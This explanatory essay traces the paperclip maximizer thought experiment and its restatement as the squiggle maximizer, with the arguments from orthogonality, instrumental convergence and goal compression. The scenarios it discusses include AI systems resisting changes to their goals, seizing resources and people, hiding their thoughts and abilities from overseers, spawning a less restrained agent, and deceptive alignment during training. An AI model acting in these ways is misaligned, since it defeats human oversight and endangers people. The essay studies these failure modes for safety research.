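# Squiggle Maximizers: The Paperclip Example Restated as a Molecular Pattern

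## The paperclip example and the ideas it was built to show

A squiggle maximizer is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that picked up its goal by accident in training and could best meet that goal by making as many squiggles as possible. A squiggle is a small physical arrangement, such as a molecule of a certain shape, that has no value to humans. The idea restates an older and much better known thought experiment, the paperclip maximizer, which is a hypothetical AI that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. If it were capable enough, it would turn the Earth, including the people on it, and then a good part of space into paperclips, without bearing people any ill will. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, both described the example in writing in 2003.

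### The two texts of 2003

On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky wrote about the kind of hostile AI that worried him on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology. A reader's comment on LessWrong, the discussion site he later founded, quotes the passage as probably the first mention of the paperclip idea. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have been less disturbed if he had expected such AIs to have any of the qualities then under discussion. He expected only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this looks extremely stupid to us because we judge it with all our moral faculties. Someone who calls endless paperclip-making stupid is comparing it with friendship, discovery or a good meal. Without those standards, it is hard to identify a mistake, since the machine predicts well, plans well and achieves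 its goal. Yudkowsky does not explain in the passage where the goal came from.

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) uses the paperclip example twice in discussing superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The example first appears in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from ordinary technology. Bostrom argues that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives, and that one of them might have a sole goal that is "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible. Later he suggests that a well-meaning team of programmers could create such a machine by making a big mistake in designing its goal system, without anyone asking for paperclips. The machine would then begin turning "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. Bostrom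 thought the same sort of mistake could also have a subtler result, a false utopia that looks desirable today but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, reports Bostrom's complaint that people picture a superintelligence as a particularly clever maths nerd, a human type with some traits exaggerated. Bostrom meant the paperclip example to counter this habit, and paperclips suit the purpose because no human type cares about them as much as the imagined machine does.

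It is less clear who thought of the example first. Successive versions of LessWrong's user-edited encyclopedia entry, *Paperclip Maximizer*, credited Bostrom's paper, then conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky around 2003, then Yudkowsky's message. The question matters because Yudkowsky later made claims about what the example originally meant, which carry more weight if the example was his.

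### What the machine maximizes

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, a short reference entry, gives the machine a utility function that is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If there are ever *n* paperclips, and paperclip *i* lasts *Tᵢ* seconds, then up to a constant factor

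*U* = *T₁* + *T₂* + … + *Tₙ*

One paperclip that lasts a thousand years therefore counts as much as a thousand paperclips that last one year each. The sum has no upper limit, and the trillionth paperclip adds as much as the first if it lasts as long.

The agent does not know for certain what its actions will bring about, so it weighs each outcome by its probability. An expected-utility maximizer picks the action *a* with the highest value of

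*EU*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability the agent gives to *o* if it does *a*. Suppose it can run a small workshop that will certainly yield 10 million paperclips, or try to seize a steelworks, with a one in ten chance of a billion paperclips and otherwise none. Suppose too that all the paperclips last equally long. The workshop is worth 10 million and the seizure 100 million, so the agent goes for the steelworks. The harm to the steelworkers does not come into the calculation at all, because the formula has no term for it.

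Yudkowsky allows for a machine with limited computing power, which overlooks some options and misjudges others. The example requires only that, of any two actions whose consequences the machine has evaluated, it prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

### Why intelligence would not cure it

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake, not as a step toward something else. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, or "orthogonal" in geometry, so that an agent's position on one does not fix its position on the other. The thesis answers the natural objection that a machine clever enough to take a planet apart would also notice that paperclips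 are not worth a planet.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which doesn't include good judgement about ends. He borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains unless they will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Monday. Parfit argued that some preferences like this are irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be a superb planner, and planning is what makes a machine powerful.

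The thesis gets some support from David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, the machine could learn every truth about human welfare and keep making paperclips. But Bostrom does not rest the thesis on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire could override them, or a machine might be highly intelligent without holding those beliefs. Someone might also be able to build a mind so alien that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

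Yudkowsky (2016) put the thesis more bluntly in a challenge to the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubted that unfriendly AI was a likely disaster. In Yudkowsky's version, intelligence can serve "any compact goal" and moral internalism is false. Moral internalism is roughly the view that whoever grasps a moral truth is thereby moved to act on it. Bostrom's weaker version could still be true if moral truths motivate everyone who fully grasps them, provided a machine can be an excellent planner while lacking whatever it takes to grasp them. Even Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he found the other formulations too full of jargon to be sure about.

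The thesis is also a weak claim, and Bostrom presents it as one. It concerns which minds are logically possible and does not establish how likely a real machine is to end up with any particular goal. He notes small exceptions, such as a very simple system without the memory to hold complex motives, or a self-modifying mind that badly wants to be stupid and so does not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds that a paperclip goal would be easier to build than a humanlike set of values, but this is an engineering judgement that needs its own support.

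### Why it would want the whole planet

A machine could have the goal of making paperclips and pursue it harmlessly on a small scale. Bostrom needs a second idea, instrumental convergence, to explain how that goal could lead to the end of the world. This is the idea that certain intermediate aims are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include staying in existence, improving technology and acquiring more resources.

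A paperclip maximizer needs matter and energy to make paperclips, and more of either lets it make more. Yudkowsky's entry adds negentropy (roughly, the orderliness that lets energy do useful work), the technology for colonizing galaxies, and whatever science that technology requires. In the statement that Caplan reprints, a paperclip maximizer does not hate you, but you are made of atoms it could use for paperclips, so leaving you alive means fewer paperclips. Bostrom observes in a footnote that humans might be threats to such a machine and are certainly physical resources.

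Bostrom doubts that an agent's demand for resources would level off, because it could build self-reproducing space probes. Once it can make one that works, a single launch is enough to gradually settle a large part of the observable universe, so even marginal gains would justify the launch. A modest goal may not limit resource use either. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, still spend resources on checking repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the last, but if checking uses up nothing that matters to the agent, and it has nothing better to do, it has no reason to stop.

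These conclusions depend on the agent's circumstances. An agent that cannot expand easily may find that more resources are not worth the effort, and one that arrives late may find that rivals already hold everything worth taking. Bostrom concedes that other powerful agents complicate matters in ways nobody yet understood well. But good behaviour under such conditions would be poor evidence about an agent's goal. On Bostrom's account, an agent that cooperates because cooperation currently yields more paperclips has a reason to turn on its makers as soon as that changes.

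### Why it would not change its mind

The machine would not change its goal or willingly let anyone else change it. Suppose it considers rewriting itself to value staples. It predicts that a very capable agent would then be making staples. It scores that future with its present utility function, which counts paperclips. The future contains hardly any, so the machine leaves its goal alone. By the same reasoning, it would resist anyone who tried to alter the goal from outside. It would still revise its intermediate aims freely, such as switching from steel to a better material if that led to more paperclips.

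Bostrom's 2003 paper states this argument in general form and presents it as reassuring. If your top goal is X, and becoming someone who wants Y would make X less likely, you will not rationally turn yourself into someone who wants Y. A superintelligence that starts out friendly can therefore be relied on not to discard its friendliness, just as a true friend would not try to become someone who wishes you harm. The same reasoning implies that a superintelligence that starts out with a bad goal would not discard that goal either.

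Bostrom restricted the argument to agents with a definite goal structure and a clear top goal. Humans have competing drives and may have no top goal, so he did not think the argument had to apply to them. By 2012 he had also listed situations in which even an agent with a clear top goal might change its final goals. It might do so to become a partner whose promises others can verify, because others have preferences about its goals, or because it has a final goal about what sort of agent to be. It might also discard part of its utility function if that part takes more resources to store than it is ever likely to be worth.

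None of these involves the machine realizing that paperclips are pointless, which is what most people have in mind. Keith Henson raised that possibility on the SL4 mailing list in February 2004, suggesting that the machine might rethink what paperclips are for. In that exchange, *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, Yudkowsky held that the target stays constant and only the aim gets updated. The machine has no further purpose for paperclips that it could rethink.

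### Two ways to arrive at a bad goal

The paperclip example starts with a machine that already has its goal. AI researchers now distinguish two ways a machine could end up with a bad goal.

Outer misalignment occurs when developers specify or reward the wrong goal. One example comes from a real 2003 proposal for an AI that would aim at human happiness as shown in faces, voices and body language. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quotes Yudkowsky's objection that quintillions of microscopic mannequins would also satisfy this goal. Yudkowsky expected the flaw to stay hidden until the AI had the power to replace people with mannequins.

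Inner misalignment occurs when training leaves a system with a different goal from the one it was trained toward. Suppose a developer rewards a robot for reaching the exit of a maze, and every exit in the training mazes has a green sign over it. The reward is correct, but the robot may learn the goal of reaching green signs instead, and nobody will know until it enters a maze with a green sign away from the exit.

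The best-known version of the paperclip story is about outer misalignment. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 profile of Bostrom, tells it in the usual way: the owners of a paperclip factory ask a powerful system to increase output, and they get more paperclips. The profile then quotes Bostrom's 2003 paper, which mentions no such factory or task. Bostrom described programmers making a mistake when designing a goal system. That is still nearer to outer than to inner misalignment, since he imagined people writing down a goal rather than training a system and seeing what results. According to LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Yudkowsky has since said that he meant inner misalignment all along, and the new name reflects that reading.

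If he is right about the lesson, more careful instructions would not have saved anyone in the story. But the story then needs a reason to expect that training would produce such a simple and useless goal. In the earlier version, a factory owner's order explained the goal.

Describing the goal as a physical pattern creates another difficulty. The argument that the machine keeps its goal assumes that it can count paperclips in any future it considers. But the machine also does whatever science its project requires, and science sometimes replaces the basic things a theory is about. In a 2012 footnote, Bostrom remarks that an agent whose ontology changes (the set of things and states that its model of the world is built from) might restate its goal in the new terms, but he does not say how. If a machine's goal is to have as many molecules of a certain shape as possible, and its best physics no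 longer includes molecules, it is unclear what the machine should count.

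## How the paperclip was restated as a molecular squiggle

In Yudkowsky's restated example, the developers want something sensible and nobody mentions paperclips to the machine. He set it out most fully in a passage later quoted by Rob Bensinger, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI pursue the aims its developers intend. The passage mentions Tensorflow, a machine-learning library that Google released in November 2015, so Yudkowsky wrote it more than twelve years after his paperclip message of March 2003.

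### A goal nobody chose

The story starts with a company that is trying to teach its research AI something, "maybe just obey human orders in a safe way", and seems to be succeeding. But nobody can directly read the system's preferences, because they are encoded in neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from many numerical settings rather than written rules. These networks work on a model of the world that other networks have built. Parts of the system can also modify themselves, and the company trains those parts by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting the settings in small steps to improve a score.

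The developers patch the misbehaviour they notice, but they miss schemes that arise somewhere harder to inspect. Behaviour later improves and stays good because the system has become good enough at modelling people to predict what earns a reward and what its developers don't want to hear. The developers mistakenly conclude that the system finally understands what they want.

So the programmers make the system larger, and it starts to plan strategically. Six times it develops a goal of learning to hide its thoughts inside innocent-looking ones, and the programmers notice and shut the goal down, but they miss it the seventh time. When someone suggests slowing down, someone else points out that China and Russia have both stolen a six-month-old version of the code, and that Russia probably won't be careful with it. The system hides some of its new abilities and builds a second agent out in the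 world, which improves itself with fewer restraints.

In Yudkowsky's account, "undefined things happen" and a jumble of trained parts settles into an expected-utility maximizer, with a utility function over its model of the outside world. That function grew out of some criterion that played a part in training. He suggests a counter of reward signals on a graphics chip, "or God knows what". The machine then remakes everything it can reach to score as highly as possible on this function. He adds that the best configuration for "utility per unit of matter" may happen to be a tiny molecule shaped roughly like a paperclip.

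For the machine to end up making paperclip-shaped molecules, training has to happen to leave it with a particular criterion, and the best way to satisfy that criterion has to happen to be a molecule of that shape. The machine's goal need not be about molecules. Similarly, someone who craves sweetness might find that one compound is the sweetest per gram and fill the house with it, without ever having had a goal about that compound.

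LessWrong's encyclopedia entry omits this distinction. It defines the squiggle maximizer as a machine whose goal is simply to have as many molecular squiggles as possible. That is a pattern goal, a goal of having as many instances as possible of a specified physical arrangement. A machine with that goal would fill space with the same molecule as the machine in Yudkowsky's passage, but Yudkowsky's machine would switch to a different molecule if it found one that scored better.

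Yudkowsky offers the story, a long chain of events, as what happens "as near as I can figure". When someone quoted it in a later discussion about what a trained AI would want, a reader objected that the ending was very improbable. The person who had quoted it agreed, and thought Yudkowsky would too, since the molecule was only an example of what might come out of a process with many steps that nobody can yet predict. That is a reasonable defence of the molecule, but it means the passage shows how training could leave a machine with a goal nobody chose and gives little reason to think it would. Yudkowsky does not define the crucial step, where trained parts turn into a single-minded maximizer.

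### From the interview to the new name

By early 2018 he was telling a short version in public. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a podcast transcript published that February, Harris asks where the paperclips came from. Yudkowsky recalls arguing with people who thought humans had no right to constrain minds smarter than their own, because such minds would surely create something worthwhile. He remembers replying that the AI might end up with "a randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happens to be a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip.

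"Randomly rolled" has a fairly exact meaning in this literature. Yudkowsky's reference entry links to a definition of a random utility function as one drawn from the space of all formal utility functions according to some simple probability rule, such as one that favours functions a short computer program can specify. Nobody thinks that training picks goals this way. In a December 2018 tweet, Yudkowsky more carefully described a utility function that "from our perspective seems randomly-rolled".

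In the conversation with Harris, he also complained that, as people passed the example on, it had become a story about an AI that runs a paperclip factory and takes over the universe. He objected that the first general AI will come out of a laboratory that is trying to build one, just as the first aeroplane didn't assemble itself in a junk heap. He also said the people in that laboratory will not be foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips, make money or end all war. He called these Hollywood plots, which need somebody to be stupid. He worried instead that it is technically hard to give an AI a particular goal and have it keep that goal, so that it ends up doing something random.

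The restated example contradicts the usual picture, which Harris had expressed a few minutes earlier. According to MIRI's transcript, he said that no goals will arrive in these systems "apart from the ones we put in there". Many people find that reassuring, and it is consistent with the order-based story, in which the machine has exactly the goal somebody gave it.

Yudkowsky sharpened his complaint in October 2022, when he wrote in a Twitter exchange that the popular reading was "exactly the misunderstanding I'm complaining about" and called the lesson people drew from it "false and not valuable". This baffled some readers who knew the subject well. One wrote in January 2023 that he had begun to question his own sanity, because he had seen the example in that form almost everywhere, including in introductions to AI risk by people who shared Yudkowsky's worries.

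By 5 April 2023 LessWrong's encyclopedia entry had its new title. The site's revision history shows that Raymond Arnold, one of its editors, made the change in two steps. In the first, he changed "paperclip" to "squiggle" in the main definitions and added a historical note, in which he stated as fact that the originally intended lesson was about inner misalignment. In the second, he revised the note to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" this. The later wording is better because the only evidence for the claim at that point was Yudkowsky's own account of what he had meant.

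Both the old name and the older story are still in use. Yudkowsky's short reference entry is now also on LessWrong, where editors last updated it in October 2025. It is still called *Paperclip maximizer* and refers readers to the squiggle page. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun introduces the thought experiment as one about "poorly specified artificial intelligence" and asks readers to imagine giving a capable AI the single objective of making paperclips.

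### Whether this was always the meaning

The March 2003 message only partly matches what Yudkowsky remembered in 2018. As he recalled, he was answering people who expected hostile AIs to have admirable qualities, but he did not write about training, a goal that came out at random, or molecules.

Yudkowsky believes he wrote a fuller version somewhere. In February 2023 he offered $200 for the email in which he first described losing control of an AI's utility function and finding that tiny paperclip-shaped molecules fulfil it most efficiently. He probably sent it to the Extropians or SL4 list. Finding the email would settle the question, but without it, the claim about 2003 rests on his memory of a discussion about fifteen years before he described it to Harris.

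His writing from 2008 supports him better. He told a closely related story twice that year, in the 24 August blog post "Magical Categories" and in a book chapter on AI and global risk. In the story, a system learns to recognize smiles, which its makers use as a stand-in for human happiness. Once it is powerful enough to act on what it has learned, it ends up "tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces", as quoted in LessWrong's entry, instead of making anyone happy.

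Much of the restated example is already here: the makers mean well, the problem arises through training, and a small pattern of no value fills the galaxy. The idea of a tiny pattern is older still. In 2003, Yudkowsky used microscopic mannequins to make the same objection to Hibbard's proposal.

But the goal in the smile story isn't arbitrary. A galaxy of tiny smiling faces is recognizably a failed attempt at what the makers asked for, and anyone could trace the disaster to their decision to use smiles as a measure of happiness. That makes it mostly a case of outer misalignment. It also involves some inner misalignment, since the makers had living people in mind and the system learned a category that includes tiny faces that belong to no one. In the later passage, the path from what the developers wanted to what the machine builds is so long and tangled that you couldn't infer anything about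 their aim from the molecule.

By 2008 Yudkowsky had the idea of a trained system whose learned criterion is best met by something tiny and worthless, and he had been using paperclips as his standard worthless object for five years. He may well have combined these ideas in 2003, as he remembers, but he has not shown that he did. The terms "inner" and "outer" alignment came into use long after 2003, so the lesson in the historical note at best restates what he meant then in later terms.

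Some LessWrong readers objected to the new title regardless of the idea's history. One commenter on the entry argued that literal paperclip maximization, as usually understood, is not an example of squiggle maximization. If the two were once the same idea, this commenter wrote, that is "just etymology" and doesn't entitle anyone to decide what the words mean now. A second commenter agreed that the concepts are different, saying that the paperclip story is a good way to introduce newcomers to the subject, while the squiggle maximizer is a theory about what an AI would do after killing everyone. Elsewhere on the site, another critic complained that the editors had retagged old essays about paperclip maximizers and removed the idea from the record in the form people had known.

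These objections seem right about usage. Bostrom gave the reading that blames the designers in 2003, within months of Yudkowsky's message, so it isn't a later distortion. One reader who sided with Yudkowsky thought that always using paperclips as the example had contributed to the misunderstanding. If writers had used several worthless objects, listeners could have worked out what the objects had in common.

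The second commenter also asked where anyone had argued that molecular squiggles are a more likely outcome than paperclips, or than anything else. A partial answer concerns size.

### Why the pattern is small

Suppose a machine has *N* atoms to work with, and that each instance of the thing it wants uses up *c* atoms and scores *v* points. It can make *N*/*c* instances, so its total score is

*U* = *N* × *v* / *c*

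Once the machine has taken all the matter it can reach, it cannot do much about *N*. It can still choose what to make, and it will make whatever has the highest *v*/*c*, the "utility per unit of matter" in Yudkowsky's passage. If everything that counts scores one point regardless of size, the machine gets the highest ratio by making each instance out of as few atoms as possible.

A one-gram steel paperclip is nearly all iron, contains about 10²² atoms, and scores one point. If a pattern of 100 atoms also scores one point, the same metal makes about 10²⁰ of them and scores 10²⁰ points. A machine that kept making office-sized paperclips would miss nearly all of the score it could have had.

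The machine needs energy as well as matter to make its patterns, and under Yudkowsky's scoring rule, the score also depends on how long each pattern lasts. A flimsy ten-atom pattern that needs constant repair could therefore yield a lower score from the same resources than a sturdy one of a hundred atoms. The machine would choose the pattern that yields the highest score for the matter and energy used, which will usually be a very small one.

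This result holds only if the scores of separate instances are added together, instances have no minimum size, later instances are worth as much as earlier ones, and an instance counts the same whatever surrounds it.

A decomposable goal is one whose total score is the sum of separate scores for separate parts of the world. A machine that scores the future by the mass of the largest paperclip in it has a goal that is not decomposable. For this machine, 10²⁰ identical tiny paperclips would score no higher than one, so it would put all the metal it could find into a single gigantic paperclip.

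In ordinary English, a paperclip has a minimum size. A hundred atoms cannot hold two sheets of paper together, and most people would say that such a thing isn't a paperclip, whatever its shape. If the machine's goal requires a gram of steel in each paperclip, the machine would still trim every clip to exactly one gram, but a tonne of steel would yield at most a million points, and no chemistry could raise that number. The molecular version therefore needs a goal that rewards shape, or some other property a molecule can have, regardless of size.

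If the machine values only one kind of object, it may still make them as small as it can when returns diminish. For example, if its score is the square root of the number of objects, more is still better. The result fails if the returns stop altogether. A machine that gains nothing after its millionth paperclip has no reason to shrink them once it has enough steel for a million big ones.

It also fails if the machine's goal includes several kinds of thing, each with diminishing returns. Let *a* be the number of squiggles made of 100 atoms and *b* the number made of 10,000 atoms. If the score is *a* + *b*, the machine does best by putting every atom into small squiggles. If the score is √*a* + √*b*, it does best by putting about 1 per cent of its matter into large ones, because a few large squiggles add more to the score than using the same atoms to enlarge an already vast stock of small ones.

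Requiring a context for the paperclip can greatly increase the number of atoms needed per point. Suppose a paperclip counts only while it holds together papers that some living person wants to keep. Every point then requires a person as well as a clip, and a human body contains roughly 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. Even if each person has a thousand clipped documents, that is 7 × 10²⁴ atoms of person per point, several hundred times the number in the clip. Shrinking the clip would save almost nothing. The machine would save more by finding whatever takes the fewest atoms to make and still counts as a person under its goal.

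The pattern is small because the goal adds up separate scores, whether or not the pattern is worth anything. Total utilitarianism, the ethical theory that ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, also adds up separate scores. An agent that maximized this sum would have the same reason to look for the smallest and least resource-intensive mind that can be happy.

The arithmetic answers only part of the commenter's question, because it explains why a machine with a goal of this form would make molecules rather than office supplies, but not why training would produce such a goal. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, tried to explain the latter in a July 2024 essay arguing that more intelligent systems will tend to have simpler goals.

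### What the example has to carry

The essay led to an exchange in which Ngo asked Yudkowsky how much he meant by the squiggles. Yudkowsky first wrote that it doesn't matter whether they are small and simple, and that they could be bigger and more complicated, "like building giant mechanical clocks". He then amended this slightly, writing that smallness is more likely than chance, but that neither his other predictions nor his argument about policy depends on it.

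His reason for expecting small things is the one above, in everyday terms. People do not make paperclips the size of skyscrapers, and they buy cookies that cost a dollar, not a hundred thousand dollars, because whatever they overspend on one thing is unavailable for the next. Many different utility functions would give one point per thing, and a machine with any of them would make each thing as small as it could be and still count. He called this "an obvious kind of guess" and said it could turn out false in many ways.

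His example does depend on the result being worthless. Giant squiggles of nickel, each as big as a solar system, would in his view be no better than tiny ones, "even from a very embracing and cosmopolitan perspective on value". A cosmopolitan perspective here does not require the future to look human. In MIRI's transcript, he tells Harris that there may be things we could not understand now but would value very highly if we did, and he is willing to count all of those as good outcomes. He does not include paperclips, which he thinks would still seem pointless however long we looked at one.

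With this condition, Yudkowsky answers the people he remembered arguing with in 2003, who suspected that anyone who wanted to constrain a superintelligence was merely attached to human ways. He can allow for a future of strange minds with strange pleasures and still object to one that contains nothing except squiggles. Because of the condition, proof that the machine would build clocks instead of molecular squiggles would not weaken his argument. It would be seriously weakened if someone gave good reason to think that the goals left by training would usually include something worth having, even by accident.

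A reader of Ngo's essay recalled Yudkowsky writing that a superintelligence with the goal of filling the universe with sixteen kinds of thing wipes out humanity just as surely as one with the goal of filling it with a single kind. On this view, the mixed goals that break the smallness argument are no safer for people than a single goal.

Ngo told Yudkowsky that he used molecular squiggles because they are an unusually clean case, in which nobody could doubt that the outcome has no value. He then asked roughly how likely it is that a misaligned superintelligence would mainly value small molecular squiggles rather than something else. Yudkowsky answered "maybe 1:3 against", or one in four. He admitted that he had never thought about the question before that day, but said the figure did not sound wrong by more than one or two orders of magnitude in either direction.

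A margin of two orders of magnitude either way puts odds of 1:3 anywhere from 1:300 to 100:3, a probability of about 0.3 to 97 per cent. A reader of the LessWrong entry had asked whether every superintelligence with inner misalignment is supposed to be a squiggle maximizer, or whether these are only one type. Yudkowsky's central guess implies that three in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on something other than tiny squiggles.

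Ngo also said that clocks are not very complicated, and asked whether an AI's goals might be as complicated as a person's preferences about how civilization should be organized. Yudkowsky said it would not shock him if they turned out far more complicated than human goals. He thought this would most likely happen if gradient descent gave a system internal preferences much faster than evolution and experience gave them to us, and a good share of those preferences survived when the system reflected on what it wants. He considered the second step much less probable than the first, but still possible. Alternatively, he suggested, a lot of odd, detailed noise could get into the first version of the system's process of reflection and become fixed there.

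## The argument that intelligence compresses goals into simple patterns

In his July 2024 essay, Ngo suggests that intelligence itself might push a machine toward a goal that adds up separate scores. He describes the argument as the version of Yudkowsky's case for inner misalignment that he wishes he had known a few years earlier. He doesn't claim that it is new, that he accepts it, or that Yudkowsky would, and he set out his own doubts in two follow-up essays. One reader told him it did not sound like an argument Yudkowsky would make.

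Ngo argues that more intelligent systems have more compressed representations, meaning they store what they know in a shorter form. The second premise is that the simplest goals to represent are sums of scores for many small parts of the world, taken over a very large region. Ngo concludes that as AIs become more intelligent, their goals will drift toward such sums, which look roughly like squiggle maximization.

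### Intelligence as compression

Ngo treats intelligence as the ability to find and use patterns in the world. Someone who recognizes a cat in a photograph can remember "a cat" and a few oddities instead of the colour of every pixel. Similarly, a scientific law summarizes thousands of measurements. Compression software also works this way. The best-known advocate of the view that intelligence is compression is Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who founded a prize for compressing text. Ngo thinks modern AI has vindicated him, since today's systems gained much of their ability by learning to predict parts of their data from other parts.

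He leaves open how the compression happens. It might come from training or from an AI's own reasoning, much as scientists have had breakthroughs while arguing with colleagues or dreaming. In each case, the result is a short account of a lot of data.

That claim is about beliefs, and a reader objected that Ngo hadn't connected compressed representations with simple goals. Ngo replied that by a simple goal he meant one that takes little to represent. If all of a system's representations get simpler, its representation of its goal does too.

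### Goals that add up

Ngo admits that it is hard to say much about which goals a superintelligence would find simple. He picks out two properties that he expects to go with simplicity. One is decomposability, which spares the agent from working out how the parts of the world affect one another. He lists four ways in which a goal can be a sum:

- Over time: the score for a whole history is the sum of the scores for its moments, as with an AI that earns a point for every second a lamp stays lit.
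- Over space: the score for a region is the sum of the scores for the smaller volumes inside it, as when a machine counts the squiggles in each cubic millimetre and adds the counts together.
- Over possible worlds: the score for a gamble is its expected utility, so a fair coin toss between two futures is worth half of one plus half of the other.
- Over features: the score for an outcome is the sum of the scores for its various qualities, as when a person's well-being is so many points for sleep plus so many for food.

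A goal is more decomposable over space when an agent can score smaller volumes separately, so the most decomposable goals are about very small volumes, on the scale of molecules. An agent could not score a cubic nanometre for freedom or justice, even in principle.

A commenter who knew the relevant economics corrected Ngo on two details. Ngo had suggested that an agent might fail to add up scores over possible worlds because it dislikes risk, but a risk-averse agent can still add up scores weighted by probability. If an agent's score is the square root of the number of squiggles, a certain 36 squiggles score 6, while a coin toss between 100 and none scores only 5, although it yields 50 squiggles on average. The agent turns down the gamble because its probability-weighted score is lower. Ngo had also contrasted features that are always worth the same amount with features that can substitute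 for each other. If the score is *x* + 2*y*, each feature is always worth the same amount, and two units of *x* can substitute for one of *y*.

The corrections don't refute Ngo's argument, but the square-root case shows that a goal can be a sum in one of his four ways without being a sum in the others. The agent in that case adds up scores over possible worlds but not over space, because the value of one more squiggle depends on how many there are elsewhere. A machine could also maximize expected utility with a utility function that depends only on freedom. So a good argument that intelligent agents maximize expected utility doesn't by itself show that they add up scores for tiny volumes, which the prediction of squiggles requires.

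Ngo has since explored goals that are not sums of features. In *On Goal-Models*, an essay published by February 2026, he suggests that an agent's goal may be more like a detailed picture of how it wants the world to be. For example, someone who wants to create a great cathedral has an ideal in mind, including how the parts fit together, and steers toward it. Asking the builder to rate every possible cathedral, or to choose between gambles on different ones, seems like the wrong question. Ngo calls the idea inchoate, and it doesn't refute his second premise, since a cathedral is not a simple goal. But it describes how a capable agent could organize its efforts around a goal that a sum of features cannot capture.

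### Why a room is more complicated than a lightcone

The other property is broad scope. An agent that wants as many squiggles as possible in this room soon has little use for more resources, so it has no reason to take over the galaxy. Ngo argues that such a limit is more complicated than it looks, because the concept of a room is tied up with human norms. It is unclear, for example, whether the doorway or the inside of a cupboard counts, or whether it is still the same room after someone knocks through a wall. People seldom need to know, but an agent that is trying hard to get more squiggles into the room will find every such case, so its goal has to cover them all.

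Physics offers cleaner limits on a goal's scope. Our lightcone is the region of space and time that something starting from here could reach without exceeding the speed of light, and its boundary doesn't depend on local customs. Ngo therefore expects the simplest versions of many goals to include "in our lightcone", and an agent with that limit has a use for every galaxy it can reach.

Scott Garrabrant, who researches the mathematics of agents, pointed out that utility functions without an upper bound violate constraints on rational choice, which an earlier version of the essay had missed when it described having no limit as simpler than having one. In a standard example, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the agent gets 2 squiggles if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one squiggle to the expected total (½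 × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite. A one-in-a-million chance of playing also has an infinite expected total, so the agent has no way to prefer playing for certain. It needs an extra rule to do so, which makes its goal more complicated than "as many squiggles as possible" suggests. Yudkowsky's scoring rule for paperclips has the same problem.

The lightcone limit helps only if the agent is sure that the number of squiggles that could fit inside is finite. Alex Zhu, another reader, noted that the limit also becomes more complicated if there are many universes, and Ngo set those complications aside. A lightcone is still easier to define than a room, but both fixes have drawbacks, and Ngo presents this part of the argument as vague and speculative.

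### How a goal could shrink behind good behaviour

One objection is that training ought to prevent this, because an AI that starts turning the laboratory into squiggles gets a low reward, and training changes it. Ngo's answer relies on deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves as its developers want because it has worked out that this will serve its own goals later.

Suppose an AI has picked up a long-term goal and understands that it is in training. If people come to trust it, they will give it more freedom, so its best plan for now is to do good work, whatever its goal is. An AI that aims to make squiggles and one that aims for a just society would give the same answers and earn the same reward, so the reward no longer keeps the goal from changing.

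Regularization still acts on the goal, however. Regularization techniques push a network toward simpler settings during training, usually so that it handles new cases better. Many people hope they will gradually remove a hidden bad goal while the system is behaving well. Ngo argues that if behaviour barely depends on the goal, pressure toward simplicity will replace a complicated goal with a simple one, whether or not the complicated one was good. A system that began with decent values could gradually lose them without its developers seeing any change.

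The same pressure could work the other way, through what Ngo had called value concretization the year before in *Value systematization*, where an agent's values become narrower and more specific. If a hidden goal hardly ever affects what the AI does, the simplest change may be to drop the goal, and the reasoning that connects it to good behaviour, and have the AI care directly about being honest and helpful. A goal about squiggles is short, but an AI that behaves well for the sake of squiggles has to connect every good act to squiggles it will make much later. Whether simplification favours squiggles depends on whether that connection takes more to represent than caring directly about honesty and helpfulness does, and Ngo has not measured either.

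### The comparison with hedonium

In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes how an agent's values could become simpler without the old ones just fading. The agent learns to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. An AI that values both appearing trustworthy and forming emotional bonds with people might come to value influence over people. One that values human morality and cooperation with other AIs might come to value benevolence toward all agents. The process can have good results, but Ngo thinks it would be hard to predict or detect.

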